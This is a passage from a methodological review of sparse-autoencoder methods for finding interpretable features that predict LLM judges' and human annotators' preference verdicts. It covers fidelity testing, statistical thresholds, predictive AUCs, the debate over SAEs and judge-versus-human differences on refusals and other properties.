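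Higher fidelity leads to better hypotheses. The researchers wrote ten descriptions of each of 20 features that predicted restaurant ratings, then compared the most faithful with the least faithful. On new reviews, marks based on the most faithful descriptions explained 76% of the variance in ratings, against 61% for the least faithful. For one feature, the most faithful description was about disputes over billing or refunds and explained 10% of the variance by itself, while the least faithful was about a restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem or complaint and explained almost none.

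For pairs, the annotator in WIMHF answers +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the signed activations. WIMHF keeps a feature if its correlation has a p-value below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.

Wedgwood and colleagues use a permutation test for the same kind of association. A description passes if the annotator's choices match the activations better than they do in nearly all random reshufflings, again after a Bonferroni correction.

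### How weak a passing description can be

A significant correlation can still be small. The test statistic for a correlation $r$ over $n$ pairs is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} .$$

With 32 features, the corrected threshold is 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which requires a $t$ of about 3.19. For 300 pairs, this is a correlation of $r \approx 0.18$, at which the marks account for only about 3% of the variation in the activations.

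Two extreme cases illustrate such a description, assuming for simplicity that all activations are equally strong, half positive and half negative. If the annotator always chooses A or B, a correlation of 0.18 means that its choice matches the feature's sign in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for coin flips. If the annotator is never wrong but usually answers "neither", the correlation is the square root of the share of pairs for which it chooses A or B. A description can then pass even if it applies to only about 10 of the 300 pairs.

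Most descriptions do better than the minimum. The average fidelity in WIMHF was 0.33, which would be about 67% agreement in the first case. This average includes features that failed the test. Even a perfect annotator could not reach a correlation of 1, because the marks don't record how strongly a feature is active.

The threshold should also be slightly higher than the one Movva and colleagues use. They pick the best of five descriptions using the same 300 pairs they then test it on, so they run up to 160 tests, not 32. Correcting for all of them would raise the minimum correlation to about 0.21. Testing the winning description on new pairs would avoid the problem. Their two-sided test can also pass a description that gets the direction backwards, so an auditor should also require a positive correlation.

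With only 100 pairs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.31, or 66% agreement, to pass. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore set a higher threshold, but they test on pairs with large activations, where the difference between the answers is easiest to see. Their Δ win-rates use every pair with a nonzero activation, including many with weak activations, on which the description is untested. WIMHF samples from all pairs with nonzero activations, so the numbers of features that pass in the two studies are not directly comparable.

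A description can pass these checks even if it is much too broad, because none of them includes pairs or texts in which the feature is inactive. For example, the refusal feature on LMArena is nonzero in 16% of pairs, and the fidelity score does not depend on whether the other 84% also contain refusals.

### Why descriptions miss

A feature's description can be too narrow because it is based on extreme examples. A typical feature in the judge study is active in about 3,500 pairs, and its description is based on five of them. If the five strongest refusals all concern sexual content, the description may mention sex even though the feature covers refusals of every kind.

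Another is that a feature may mix several concepts. WIMHF has a feature on Community Alignment for answers that leave out "social justice, environmental, and AI/data themes". A judge's response to this feature could come from any of the three. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose separate measures for such failures, which they apply to features inside language models:

- Clarity is high if texts written to fit the description activate the feature.
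- Responsiveness is high if natural texts that fit the description activate it more strongly than texts that do not.
- Purity is high if few other texts activate it strongly.

One of their features responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Natural texts gave it good responsiveness and purity. Clarity exposed the mistake, because new texts about belts did not activate the feature. (A fourth measure tests whether changing the feature changes what the model writes, which has no counterpart for an SAE on embeddings.)

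A description can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features whose descriptions best predicted the activations according to a standard single score. These descriptions were barely above average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity. An audit that relies on a single fidelity score can miss the same problem.

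*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many features can share the same adequate description. WIMHF has an example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. One feature is described as "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing" and has a Δ win-rate of −34 points, while another is described as "fulfills a harmful or unethical request instead of refusing" and has a Δ win-rate of −21 points. The features evidently differ in some way that the descriptions leave out.

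A stricter check would include examples chosen to reveal this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes language-model features using texts from every quartile of activation as well as the top. It then tests each description on texts where the feature is active and texts where it is inactive, including some inactive texts where a similar feature is active. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write descriptions and test the other's. In both preference studies, OpenAI models write the descriptions and do the annotation, so a misreading shared by the describing and annotating models could go unnoticed.

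The annotator also makes mistakes. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o, the two agreed on 93% of the texts in which GPT-4o labeled the concept absent, 79% of those in which it labeled the concept clearly present, and only 45% of those in which it labeled the concept partly present. The annotator's instructions also affect its labels. The annotator in HypotheSAEs must answer "No" when uncertain, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues tell theirs to choose A or B whenever possible, so the same description will fit more examples under the second rule.

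### Checks against people

One of WIMHF's two checks that involve people compares its features with the reasons some Community Alignment annotators wrote for preferring an answer. The method never used these explanations. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of them and asked GPT-5 whether each one mentioned any of the four features active on the corresponding pair of answers. GPT-5 found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the four features were chosen at random from the inactive ones.

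The comparison is good evidence that the descriptions name real differences between the answers, but weaker evidence about why people chose as they did. The matching ignored direction, so an explanation that praised an answer for discussing AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". An explanation that mentions any visible difference between the answers is also more likely to match an active feature, whether or not that feature predicts the choice. Broad descriptions can easily match by accident, as the 33.3% shows.

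For the other check, three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that predicted human choices. By the median rating, 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer, and all 47 were clear enough to apply to a new answer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test". The raters judged whether the descriptions were clear and worth exploring, not whether they matched the activations, so a false description could pass. Wedgwood and colleagues report no comparable check.

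### Testing the sentence on new texts

Selection establishes that a feature predicts the judge's verdicts, and the fidelity check establishes that a sentence resembles the feature. It doesn't follow that the sentence predicts the verdicts. In HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues prove how far apart the two can be. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature is active on a text and $\hat Z$ be 1 if the text has the described property. Let $S$ be the absolute difference in the average outcome between texts with a 1 and texts with a 0, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

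$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall},\ \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\ \Pr[Z = 0]\}} .$$

Here recall is the share of activating texts that have the property, and precision is the share of texts with the property that activate the feature. Suppose both are 0.8, and the feature and the property each occur in 10% of texts. The bound is then 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. If a judge passes texts with the active feature 30 points more often than others, the gap for texts with the property is at least 8 points. If the feature's gap is only 20 points, the bound doesn't guarantee a positive gap for the property. Measuring this precision also requires inactive texts, which the fidelity checks leave out.

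The bound describes the worst case, but ordinary errors also matter. Suppose a compliance feature has a Δ win-rate of 20 points, positive and negative activations are equally common, and the annotator's choice agrees with the feature's sign in 66% of active pairs. If the annotator's errors are random and the judge responds only to what the feature measures, the sentence describing the feature has a Δ of 20 × (0.66 − 0.34), or 6.4 points. At 59% agreement, it is 3.6 points. The sentence's Δ can also be larger than the feature's, because the judge may respond to the property itself, which the feature tracks imperfectly.

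The remedy is to test the sentence without the SAE, on held-out pairs, much as HypotheSAEs does for all its hypotheses. An annotator reads only the sentence and the two answers, and returns a mark $a_i$ of 1, −1 or 0. The auditor then fits

$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta a_i + \gamma\,\ell_i),$$

where $y_i = 1$ means that the judge chose A and $\ell_i$ is the difference in length. If $\beta$ is clearly different from zero and has the expected sign, the sentence predicts the verdicts.

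Features can be put into words without losing much predictive power. In HypotheSAEs, replacing the activations of 20 features with marks based on their descriptions lowered the share of variance explained in restaurant ratings by 6 percentage points and caused no loss on congressional speeches. In WIMHF, Movva and colleagues use such marks only for the dozen descriptions they compare across datasets. Wedgwood and colleagues compute every Δ win-rate from activations, so their sentences label features that predict the judges' verdicts. Nobody has yet tested whether the sentences themselves predict those verdicts.

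Annotation errors affect this regression too. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random errors mainly weaken an association, while systematic ones can distort it. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that different models make different errors, so the choice of annotating model can change the size and direction of the distortion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) treats a reversed sign as a separate kind of failure, in which the LLM's labels and the true labels both give significant results but in opposite directions.

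When the judge being audited is an LLM, the annotator may share its biases. If both tend to choose the second answer when two answers are hard to tell apart, their choices will be correlated even if the property has no effect. Suppose half the pairs are close, and both models always choose the second answer in these. In the other half, each model independently chooses each answer half the time. The correlation between the marks and the verdicts over all pairs is then 0.33. Showing the annotator each pair in a new random order removes this effect. Annotating each answer separately also works, but it misses differences of degree.

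Other shared biases are harder to remove. A model may be more likely to label an answer concrete or empathetic if it would also rate that answer highly, and an annotator from the judge's family may favour the same answers as the judge. Using an annotator from another provider helps. For a stronger check, people can label a random sample of the pairs for the property, without having to judge which answer is better. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes methods, such as prediction-powered inference, that use a small human-labelled sample to correct a regression on many machine labels. In outline, the auditor runs the regression on the small sample with each kind of label, then uses the difference between the coefficients to adjust the coefficient from the full set. The paper also finds that keeping the annotator's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can make the corrected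 estimate more precise.

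## How well the features predict the evaluator

A hypothesis about a judge is worth testing only if the features behind it help predict the judge's verdicts. Researchers have tested this in three settings: artificial problems with known answers, people choosing between chatbot replies, and LLM judges making the same kind of choice. The features do better than chance in all three but worse than methods that are harder to interpret, and the size of that gap varies widely.

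### Problems with known answers

Movva and colleagues first tested HypotheSAEs on tasks they had built with known answers, because nobody knows every property that drives real clicks or verdicts. They took 11,979 Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into narrow categories, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*, and labeled an article 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common categories and 0 otherwise. Given only the texts and labels, the method had to propose five hypotheses, ideally naming the five categories. A harder version used the fifteen most common categories, and a third test used about 21,000 bills from the US Congress with five topics, including the tax code.

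To score a run, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini mark whether each hypothesis applied to each of 2,000 held-out texts. They matched hypotheses to true categories one to one, choosing the pairing with the strongest correlations, and computed an F1 score for each match. They ran three other methods on the same data. BERTopic groups embeddings into clusters and has a language model name each cluster. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the labels and has a language model name its hidden units. HypoGeniC shows a language model some labelled examples and asks it directly for hypotheses.

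| Average F1 | Wikipedia, 5 categories | Wikipedia, 15 categories | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

In their abstract, Movva and colleagues report an advantage of "at least +0.06 in F1". This is the average gain over BERTopic across the three tests, not the smallest gain on any one of them. On the bills, the gain is only 0.02, and GPT-4o rated BERTopic's wording as closer to the true topics.

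Most of the errors on the five-category test were hypotheses that were too broad or too narrow. HypotheSAEs found the *Simpsons* category almost perfectly (F1 of 0.92), but it narrowed "roads in the northeastern United States" to "New York State Routes" (0.71) and broadened "battles since 1800" to "historical battles" (0.36). The same kind of error is likely when auditing a judge. For example, the method might produce a hypothesis about refusals in general when the judge only rewards refusals of medical questions.

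These tests are also easier than auditing a judge, because their labels follow a fixed rule based entirely on topic, which embeddings encode well. A judge's verdicts depend on how an answer is written too, and some would change if the judge were given the same pair again.

### Headlines, reviews and speeches

The three real datasets have no answer key, so Movva and colleagues counted how many of each method's 20 written hypotheses were significant on held-out texts and measured how well all 20 together predicted the outcome. The table gives both figures. For reviews, the second is R², the share of variance in ratings that the hypotheses explain.

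| Method | Headlines (AUC) | Restaurant reviews (R²) | Congressional speeches (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 significant, 0.69 | 15 significant, 0.76 | 15 significant, 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1, 0.62 | 12, 0.65 | 10, 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5, 0.66 | 11, 0.58 | 8, 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3, 0.65 | 12, 0.78 | 5, 0.68 |

In total, HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the best rival produced 24. Its lead in prediction is smaller, and on reviews HypoGeniC did slightly better. But one of HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". That explains 67% of the variance in ratings by itself, but it only restates that the reviewer gave a low rating. The equivalent for a judge would be "is the better answer", which would predict nearly every verdict but wouldn't help an auditor find the judge's biases.

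Individual hypotheses usually predict very little. On headlines, the significant ones had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. But a strong bias can still have a low AUC if it applies to few answers. Suppose that in 10% of pairs exactly one answer contains a disclaimer, and that the judge picks that answer 70% of the time. The Δ win-rate is then 40 points, but the disclaimer alone predicts the verdicts with an AUC of only 0.54, because it doesn't help predict the other 90% of pairs.

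The hypotheses also improved prediction when added to earlier researchers' findings on the same data. On the speeches, counts of 300 phrases known to mark Republican or Democratic speakers gave an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised it to 0.74. On the headlines, five hypotheses from an earlier study gave 0.59, and adding the 15 new ones raised it to 0.70.

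On the speeches, NLParam took 15 hours and cost about $70, while HypoGeniC took almost 10 hours and cost $11. Both used only 20,000 of the 114,000 excerpts that HypotheSAEs processed in 18 minutes for $1.29. They are slow because a language model has to read every training text to score the hypotheses, while an SAE computes all its activations in one cheap pass. BERTopic was the cheapest, at $0.19. HypotheSAEs cost even less, $0.15, when it wrote one description per feature and skipped the fidelity check. That version still produced 14 significant hypotheses on the speeches instead of 15, with the same AUC. (All prices are from January 2025.)

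### Human choices between answers

WIMHF is closer to the auditing problem, because its data are choices between two answers. Movva and colleagues compared three predictors of those choices. The first was a reward model, fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B on each dataset to estimate the best achievable result. (An 8-billion-parameter version was hardly more accurate, at 68.7% against 68.6% on the largest dataset.) The other two were logistic regressions, one on the difference between the two answers' embeddings and one on the 32 SAE features.

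| AUC | Reward model | Embeddings | SAE features | SAE's share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

On average, the SAE features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over an AUC of 0.5, and 84% of the embeddings' gain. Each figure is the average of five separate percentages. Dividing the SAE features' average gain (0.172) by the reward model's (0.266) gives 65% instead of 67%.

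That is a good average for about four active features per pair, but the results vary widely between datasets. On LMArena, the features capture almost everything the reward model captures. On HH-RLHF, they capture less than a third of it, so explaining those annotators' choices with the features leaves out most of what made the choices predictable.

About two thirds of the average shortfall comes from replacing the reward model with a linear model on embeddings, which loses 0.063. Replacing the embeddings with SAE features loses another 0.030. A better SAE on the same embeddings could recover at most that 0.030. The 0.063 includes whatever the reward model gets from the prompt and the full wording of both answers. HH-RLHF is also the dataset where taking the prompt into account helped the embeddings most, which fits this explanation.

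### Three judges and 27,734 pairs

Wedgwood and colleagues filtered data from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM down to 27,734 pairs. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer and conversations in languages other than English, kept one row for each distinct prompt, and used only the first exchange of longer conversations. They gave the three judges a standard prompt from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges.

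| Judge | Agreement with the human choice | Average agreement with the other two judges |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 70.5% | 82.6% |

The judges agree with one another more than with people. That could come from shared biases, or from people's choices being noisier, or both.

These rates also help interpret the AUCs that follow. For a predictor that outputs only A or B, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on A verdicts and its accuracy on B verdicts. Predicting a judge's verdicts from the human choice alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.70, and predicting them from another judge's verdict would give a little over 0.8.

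Wedgwood and colleagues also had gpt-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of comments from the two Reddit forums on academic and legal advice. It agreed with the users' votes only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The model may really favour the comments that Reddit users reject, but a reversed column of labels would also produce this figure if the true agreement were about 70%, as it is elsewhere. Wedgwood and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which matters for any comparison between gpt-5.1 and Reddit users. The comparison of methods below does not use these pairs.

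### Five ways to get 32 features

Wedgwood and colleagues produced 32 features in each of five ways to find out which kind works best. For each set, they counted the features whose descriptions passed their fidelity test. They then used logistic regression on all 32 features to predict each judge's verdicts, training on 80% of the pairs and computing the AUC on the rest.

| Method | Readable features, of 32 | AUC, gpt-5.1 | AUC, claude-sonnet-4.5 | AUC, gemini-3-flash-preview |
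|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Difference SAE with 32 features | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Difference SAE with 128 features, cut to 32 by the lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Neural network trained on the verdicts, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Neural network trained on the verdicts, then an SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The last three rows give ranges because those methods use the verdicts, so each judge gets its own set of features.

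The plain 32-feature SAE is easily the most readable. It predicts slightly worse than the lasso version and PCA on differences, and far worse than the two methods that train a network on the verdicts. Letting the lasso choose from 128 features raised the AUC by 0.02 for gpt-5.1 and by 0.01 for the other two judges, but left between 1 and 11 fewer readable features. With some 5,500 test pairs, each AUC has a standard error of around 0.007. The difference between the two methods is more precise because they share their data, but a gain of 0.01 could still be luck. The paper also doesn't say whether the lasso saw the test pairs when it selected features, which would slightly inflate its AUC. For an audit, the small gain in prediction isn't worth the loss of readability, since an auditor can't do much with a predictive feature that nobody can describe.

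Every method that doesn't train a network on the verdicts predicts them less well than human preferences do. For example, knowing which answer a person preferred predicts gpt-5.1's verdicts better (0.70) than all 32 SAE features do (0.61). The features listed in an audit of these judges therefore leave much of their behaviour unexplained.

The result is also lower than the one for people. In WIMHF, separate SAEs predicted human choices on the same three datasets with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.70. A single model applies the same habits to every pair, so LLM judges might be expected to be easier to predict. One possible reason for the lower figures is that one set of 32 features and one set of coefficients had to fit all three datasets. Another is that the pairs differ. For example, WIMHF's predictions on PRISM used only the best and worst of four answers, which makes the choice more clear-cut.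 Predicting the human choices from the joint SAE's features would help to separate these explanations, but Wedgwood and colleagues do not report that figure. Without it, the AUCs do not support their argument that a shared judge makes joint training more efficient.

### Does the gap show nonlinearity?

The networks trained on the verdicts predict far better than the other methods. For gpt-5.1, their gain over chance is 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the best of the others, an improvement of 138%. For Claude and Gemini, the improvement is about 113% and 100%. Wedgwood and colleagues take this to mean that the relation between embedding differences and verdicts is significantly nonlinear. They may be right, but the networks had other advantages that could also help explain the gap.

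For each answer, the network receives the prompt's embedding, the answer's embedding, and their elementwise product and absolute difference. These 6,144 inputs pass through layers of 512, 128 and 32 units to produce a single score. The features come from the 32-unit layer. PCA with 32 components only rotates this layer and discards nothing, so the AUC in the fourth row should be essentially the same as the network's own.

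The rotation may also explain why so few of these features are readable. The final score is a weighted sum of the 32 units, so everything the network has learned about the verdict lies along one direction in that layer. That direction combines every property the judge rewards or penalizes, so no short phrase will describe it.

One advantage of the network is that it takes the prompt as input, unlike the SAE and PCA on differences. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, since adding the prompt to a linear model of human choices in WIMHF raised the average AUC by less than 0.01. But the prompt may affect LLM judges more than it affects people.

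A larger advantage is that the network's 32 units are trained to predict the verdicts, while the 32 SAE features are trained to reconstruct embeddings. Even a linear model would benefit from training on the verdicts. A logistic regression on all 1,536 dimensions of the embedding difference can use any direction that predicts the verdict, including ones that 32 features leave out. On the human data, such a regression beat the SAE features by 0.03 on average and by 0.06 on HH-RLHF.

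The most worrying possibility is that the network was tested on some of the pairs it was trained on. The appendix describes two 80/20 splits, one for training the network and another for computing the AUC, but not whether they match. If they were drawn independently, about 80% of the pairs in the AUC's test set were also in the network's training set. With roughly 3.2 million weights and about 22,000 training pairs, the network could have memorized some of the verdicts. If its AUC was 0.86 on pairs from its training set and 0.72 on new ones, for example, the reported figure would be about 0.83. The SAE and PCA on differences could not gain in this way, because they never use the verdicts.

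To limit memorization, Wedgwood and colleagues used heavy dropout and weight decay, and stopped training when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. If the two splits matched, the only remaining problem would be that they had also used the test pairs to decide when to stop, which usually makes a small difference. Still, an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84 is surprisingly high for a small network that reads only embeddings. Predicting the evaluator's choice from another frontier model's judgment of the same pair would give about the same AUC.

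Two more AUCs would largely settle the question, one for a logistic regression on embedding differences and one for a logistic regression on the network's own 6,144 inputs. Both should be measured on pairs that none of the models had trained on. If the second regression came close to the network, hidden layers would not be the reason for the gap. Wedgwood and colleagues mention running a regression of the second kind but give no result. If the gap holds up on a clean split, it shows that verdicts contain more predictable structure than 32 SAE features capture, but without these figures it doesn't show what kind of structure that is.

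### AUCs that include unreadable features

The AUCs for the 32-feature SAE are computed from all 32 features, including the 14 whose descriptions failed the fidelity test. Those 14 might contribute almost nothing or most of the gain. Wedgwood and colleagues do not report an AUC for the 18 readable features alone, which would have been a better test of what an auditor can learn.

Predicting the judges from marks based on the written descriptions would be an even stricter test, but there is no figure for that either. HypotheSAEs lost the most predictive power at a different stage on each real dataset: for headlines it was the SAE (0.08 in AUC), for speeches the selection of features, and for reviews the wording of the descriptions. An auditor could take the same measurements for a judge to find out what to improve. A large drop at the SAE stage would call for a different SAE or more pairs,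 and a large drop at the wording stage would call for better descriptions.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The case against SAEs rests partly on a study of probes, small classifiers that detect a given concept from a language model's hidden states. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They trained some probes on Gemma-2-9B's hidden states, using five standard methods, and others on SAE features of the same states.

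They then imitated a practitioner who tries every method on validation data and keeps the best one. With plenty of training data, this practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on test data was slightly worse than if SAE probes had not been available. The researchers had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, but found no meaningful improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On data that differed from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature recognized the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the phrase into French.

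Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. When they let SAE probes use every token of a text but limited the baselines to the last token, the SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of the datasets. When they gave the baselines a suitable way to use every token too, the share fell to 8.7%. Results like these, and similar ones from a second large evaluation, led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority.

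Peng and colleagues don't dispute that SAEs lose on these tasks, but they reply that the tasks start from a known concept, while SAEs are for finding unknown ones. An SAE reconstructs its input imperfectly, so its features contain less information than the original vector, and a classifier that uses the original should usually do better.

The studies of embeddings fit this reply well. In WIMHF, SAE features were worse predictors than plain embeddings on all five human datasets, which matches the probing result. But when Movva and colleagues replaced only the SAE in HypotheSAEs with simpler sources of features, they got fewer useful hypotheses.

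| Source of the 20 features | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Average predictive score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.717 |
| Embedding dimensions | 30 | 0.706 |
| PCA components | 23 | 0.697 |
| Hidden units of a network trained on the outcome | 27 | 0.699 |

The score in the last column averages the AUCs on headlines and speeches with the R² on reviews. The four sources hardly differ on this score. The SAE produces a larger number of distinct hypotheses that hold up on new texts, which an evaluation based only on prediction would not show.

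The distinction between known and unknown concepts is less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest, because Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to discover unknown ones. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, they noticed that one of the most predictive SAE features responded to punctuation. They found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, a flaw in the dataset that a classifier could exploit. When they ran a logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so they concluded that the SAE had not been necessary.

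This objection is fair when a dataset has one dominant flaw. It has less force when there are many small ones, as is usually the case for an auditor of an LLM judge, because a classifier yields a single blended feature whereas an SAE can separate several, as Kantamneni and colleagues themselves point out. It also matters that they found the flaw with the SAE first and confirmed it with the probe after they already knew what to look for.

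The two camps overlap. Neel Nanda, the senior author of the probing study, also co-wrote *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which uses SAE features to generate hypotheses about how models differ. One hypothesis was that Grok-4 asks users for more context or detail much more often than GPT-5 does. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since reported a more favourable result on distinguishing AI text from human text, finding that the cues its SAE features reveal make strong classifiers.

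A discovered feature can also help correct preference data. In WIMHF, Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters often prefer an unsafe answer to a refusal. They took the 1,000 pairs with the strongest activations on the refusal feature, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original votes. Random guessing would score 25%. Performance on the other parts stayed about the same. The experiment didn't compare the activations with a language model asked to flag refusals, so it doesn't show that they were the best way to find those pairs. Peng and colleagues' own argument implies that the language model could well do better.

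For LLM judges, the evidence that SAEs are better at discovery is still indirect. Wedgwood and colleagues show that an SAE gives 18 readable features and PCA gives 4, but they don't show that more of the SAE's written hypotheses predict verdicts on new pairs. Repeating the comparison in the last table with a judge's verdicts as the outcome would test this. At the prices reported for HypotheSAEs, it would cost a few dollars once the verdicts have been collected.

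## What the method found in three LLM judges

Wedgwood and colleagues audited three judges released in the last four months of 2025. The judges' makers have since released newer models, so the findings describe one generation of judges. Most of the findings compare the judges with the people who had voted on the same pairs.

### Agreement with people and between judges

The judges agreed with the human annotators about 70% of the time, which is typical for this kind of data. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 picked the voter's winner 2,298 times and the loser 1,102 times, or 68% agreement excluding ties. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports about 68.5% for two ensembles of LLM judges.

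Agreement also depends on how close the answers are. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts, compared with 81% between the humans. But GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% when the two models were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

The judges agree with one another in about 82% of pairs, more often than they agree with the human choices, so they tend to depart from those choices together. The published averages imply that GPT-5.1 and Gemini agreed in 82.7% of pairs, so both chose the answer the person rejected in about 21% of pairs. If each judge departed from the human choices independently, this would happen in only 9%.

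Shared tastes would produce this pattern, but so would careless human votes, because two sensible judges would both disagree with a misclick. More recent judges also seem to have much in common. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked eight LLM judges to compare chatbot answers containing advertising, with ties allowed. The best single judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, matched the human label 48% and 50% of the time in two comparisons, and a majority vote of all eight did no better. Training a small model on human preferences did help, so the labels contained a pattern that the majority vote missed.

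### Five features on which judges and people differ

Of the 18 features with faithful descriptions, Wedgwood and colleagues discuss five, chosen because the judges' Δ win-rates differed from people's. (The Δ win-rate is the change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has the property and its rival doesn't, compared with the reverse.)

| Property of the answer | Δ win-rate, judges compared with people |
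|---|---|
| fulfils a sensitive request instead of refusing | Claude about 4 points lower, the other two close to people |
| fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing | Claude and GPT-5.1 about 6 points lower |
| expresses a personal stance or identity without AI disclaimers | negative for Claude, but not for the other two judges |
| stresses concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over flexibility or uncertainty | positive for all three judges, negative for people |
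| frames situations as growth, challenge and resilience, not emotions, empathy or spirituality | negative for everyone, but at least 7 points higher for people |

These gaps are smaller than they look. A gap of 4 points in Δ means that the answer fulfilling a sensitive request wins about 2 points less often with Claude than with people. Claude may still favour the answer that complies over the one that refuses, only less than people do. The paper's introduction describes Claude as erring "strongly" on the side of refusals and AI disclaimers, which overstates a difference of this size.

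Some of the 4 points may be unrelated to refusals, because Claude's position bias alone would lower a Δ of 20 points by about 1 point.

### How large a gap has to be

The published 90% intervals are for single Δ win-rates and not for the difference between two of them, but a rough margin is easy to work out. Suppose that a feature is active in 3,500 pairs, which is about average, that its activation is positive in half of them, and that the judge and the person disagree in 30%. The standard error of the gap is then

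$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30}{1750} + \frac{0.30}{1750}} \approx 0.0185,$$

or 1.85 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.6 points either way. A gap of 4 points barely exceeds this.

With 18 features and three judges, there were 54 gaps to choose from. If the judges had the same preferences as people, about five of the 54 would still look significant at the 90% level by chance. A Bonferroni correction would require a gap of about 6.1 points. The 7-point gap on growth and empathy meets that threshold, the 6-point gaps on harmful requests are borderline, and the 4-point gap on sensitive requests falls short. A feature that is active in fewer pairs would need a larger gap.

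The refusal findings deserve a more lenient test because Pasch had already reported in 2025 that LLM judges favour refusals on ethical grounds more than people do, so the researchers did not pick the direction after seeing the data. The findings on concreteness and growth have no such support. All three judges lean the same way on both, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they evaluated the same pairs, agree with one another most of the time, and are compared with the same human votes.

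### Whose votes set the standard for refusals

The human votes in this comparison are a doubtful standard for refusals. LMArena voters' dislike of refusals is the largest effect Movva and colleagues found in that dataset (Δ = −31 points), but the refusals in the most strongly activating pairs were mostly correct. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that general votes from the site do little to encourage answers that are less harmful or that raise ethical considerations.

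Unlike LMArena voters, HH-RLHF annotators tended to disfavor responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests (Δ = −14 points). A judge that seems prudish compared with LMArena voters could therefore seem permissive compared with HH-RLHF annotators.

The choice of standard also affects LMArena's well-known chatbot ranking, which is based on these votes. Reversing the same 1,000 votes that Movva and colleagues corrected for their reward model raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points on the site's Elo scale and moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

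Refusals can be a fault. In PRISM, annotators strongly favoured informative answers over refusals and brief acknowledgments, with a Δ of 44 points. A judge would be wrong to reward an assistant for declining to explain a religious doctrine. The pooled feature for sensitive requests may cover both justified and unjustified refusals, so its Δ may average over them.

Claude's negative Δ for a personal stance without disclaimers is just as hard to classify, because the description covers both expressing an opinion and claiming an identity. An auditor might want a judge to penalize a chatbot for talking about its childhood, but not for recommending one of two films.

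### Concreteness, growth and empathy

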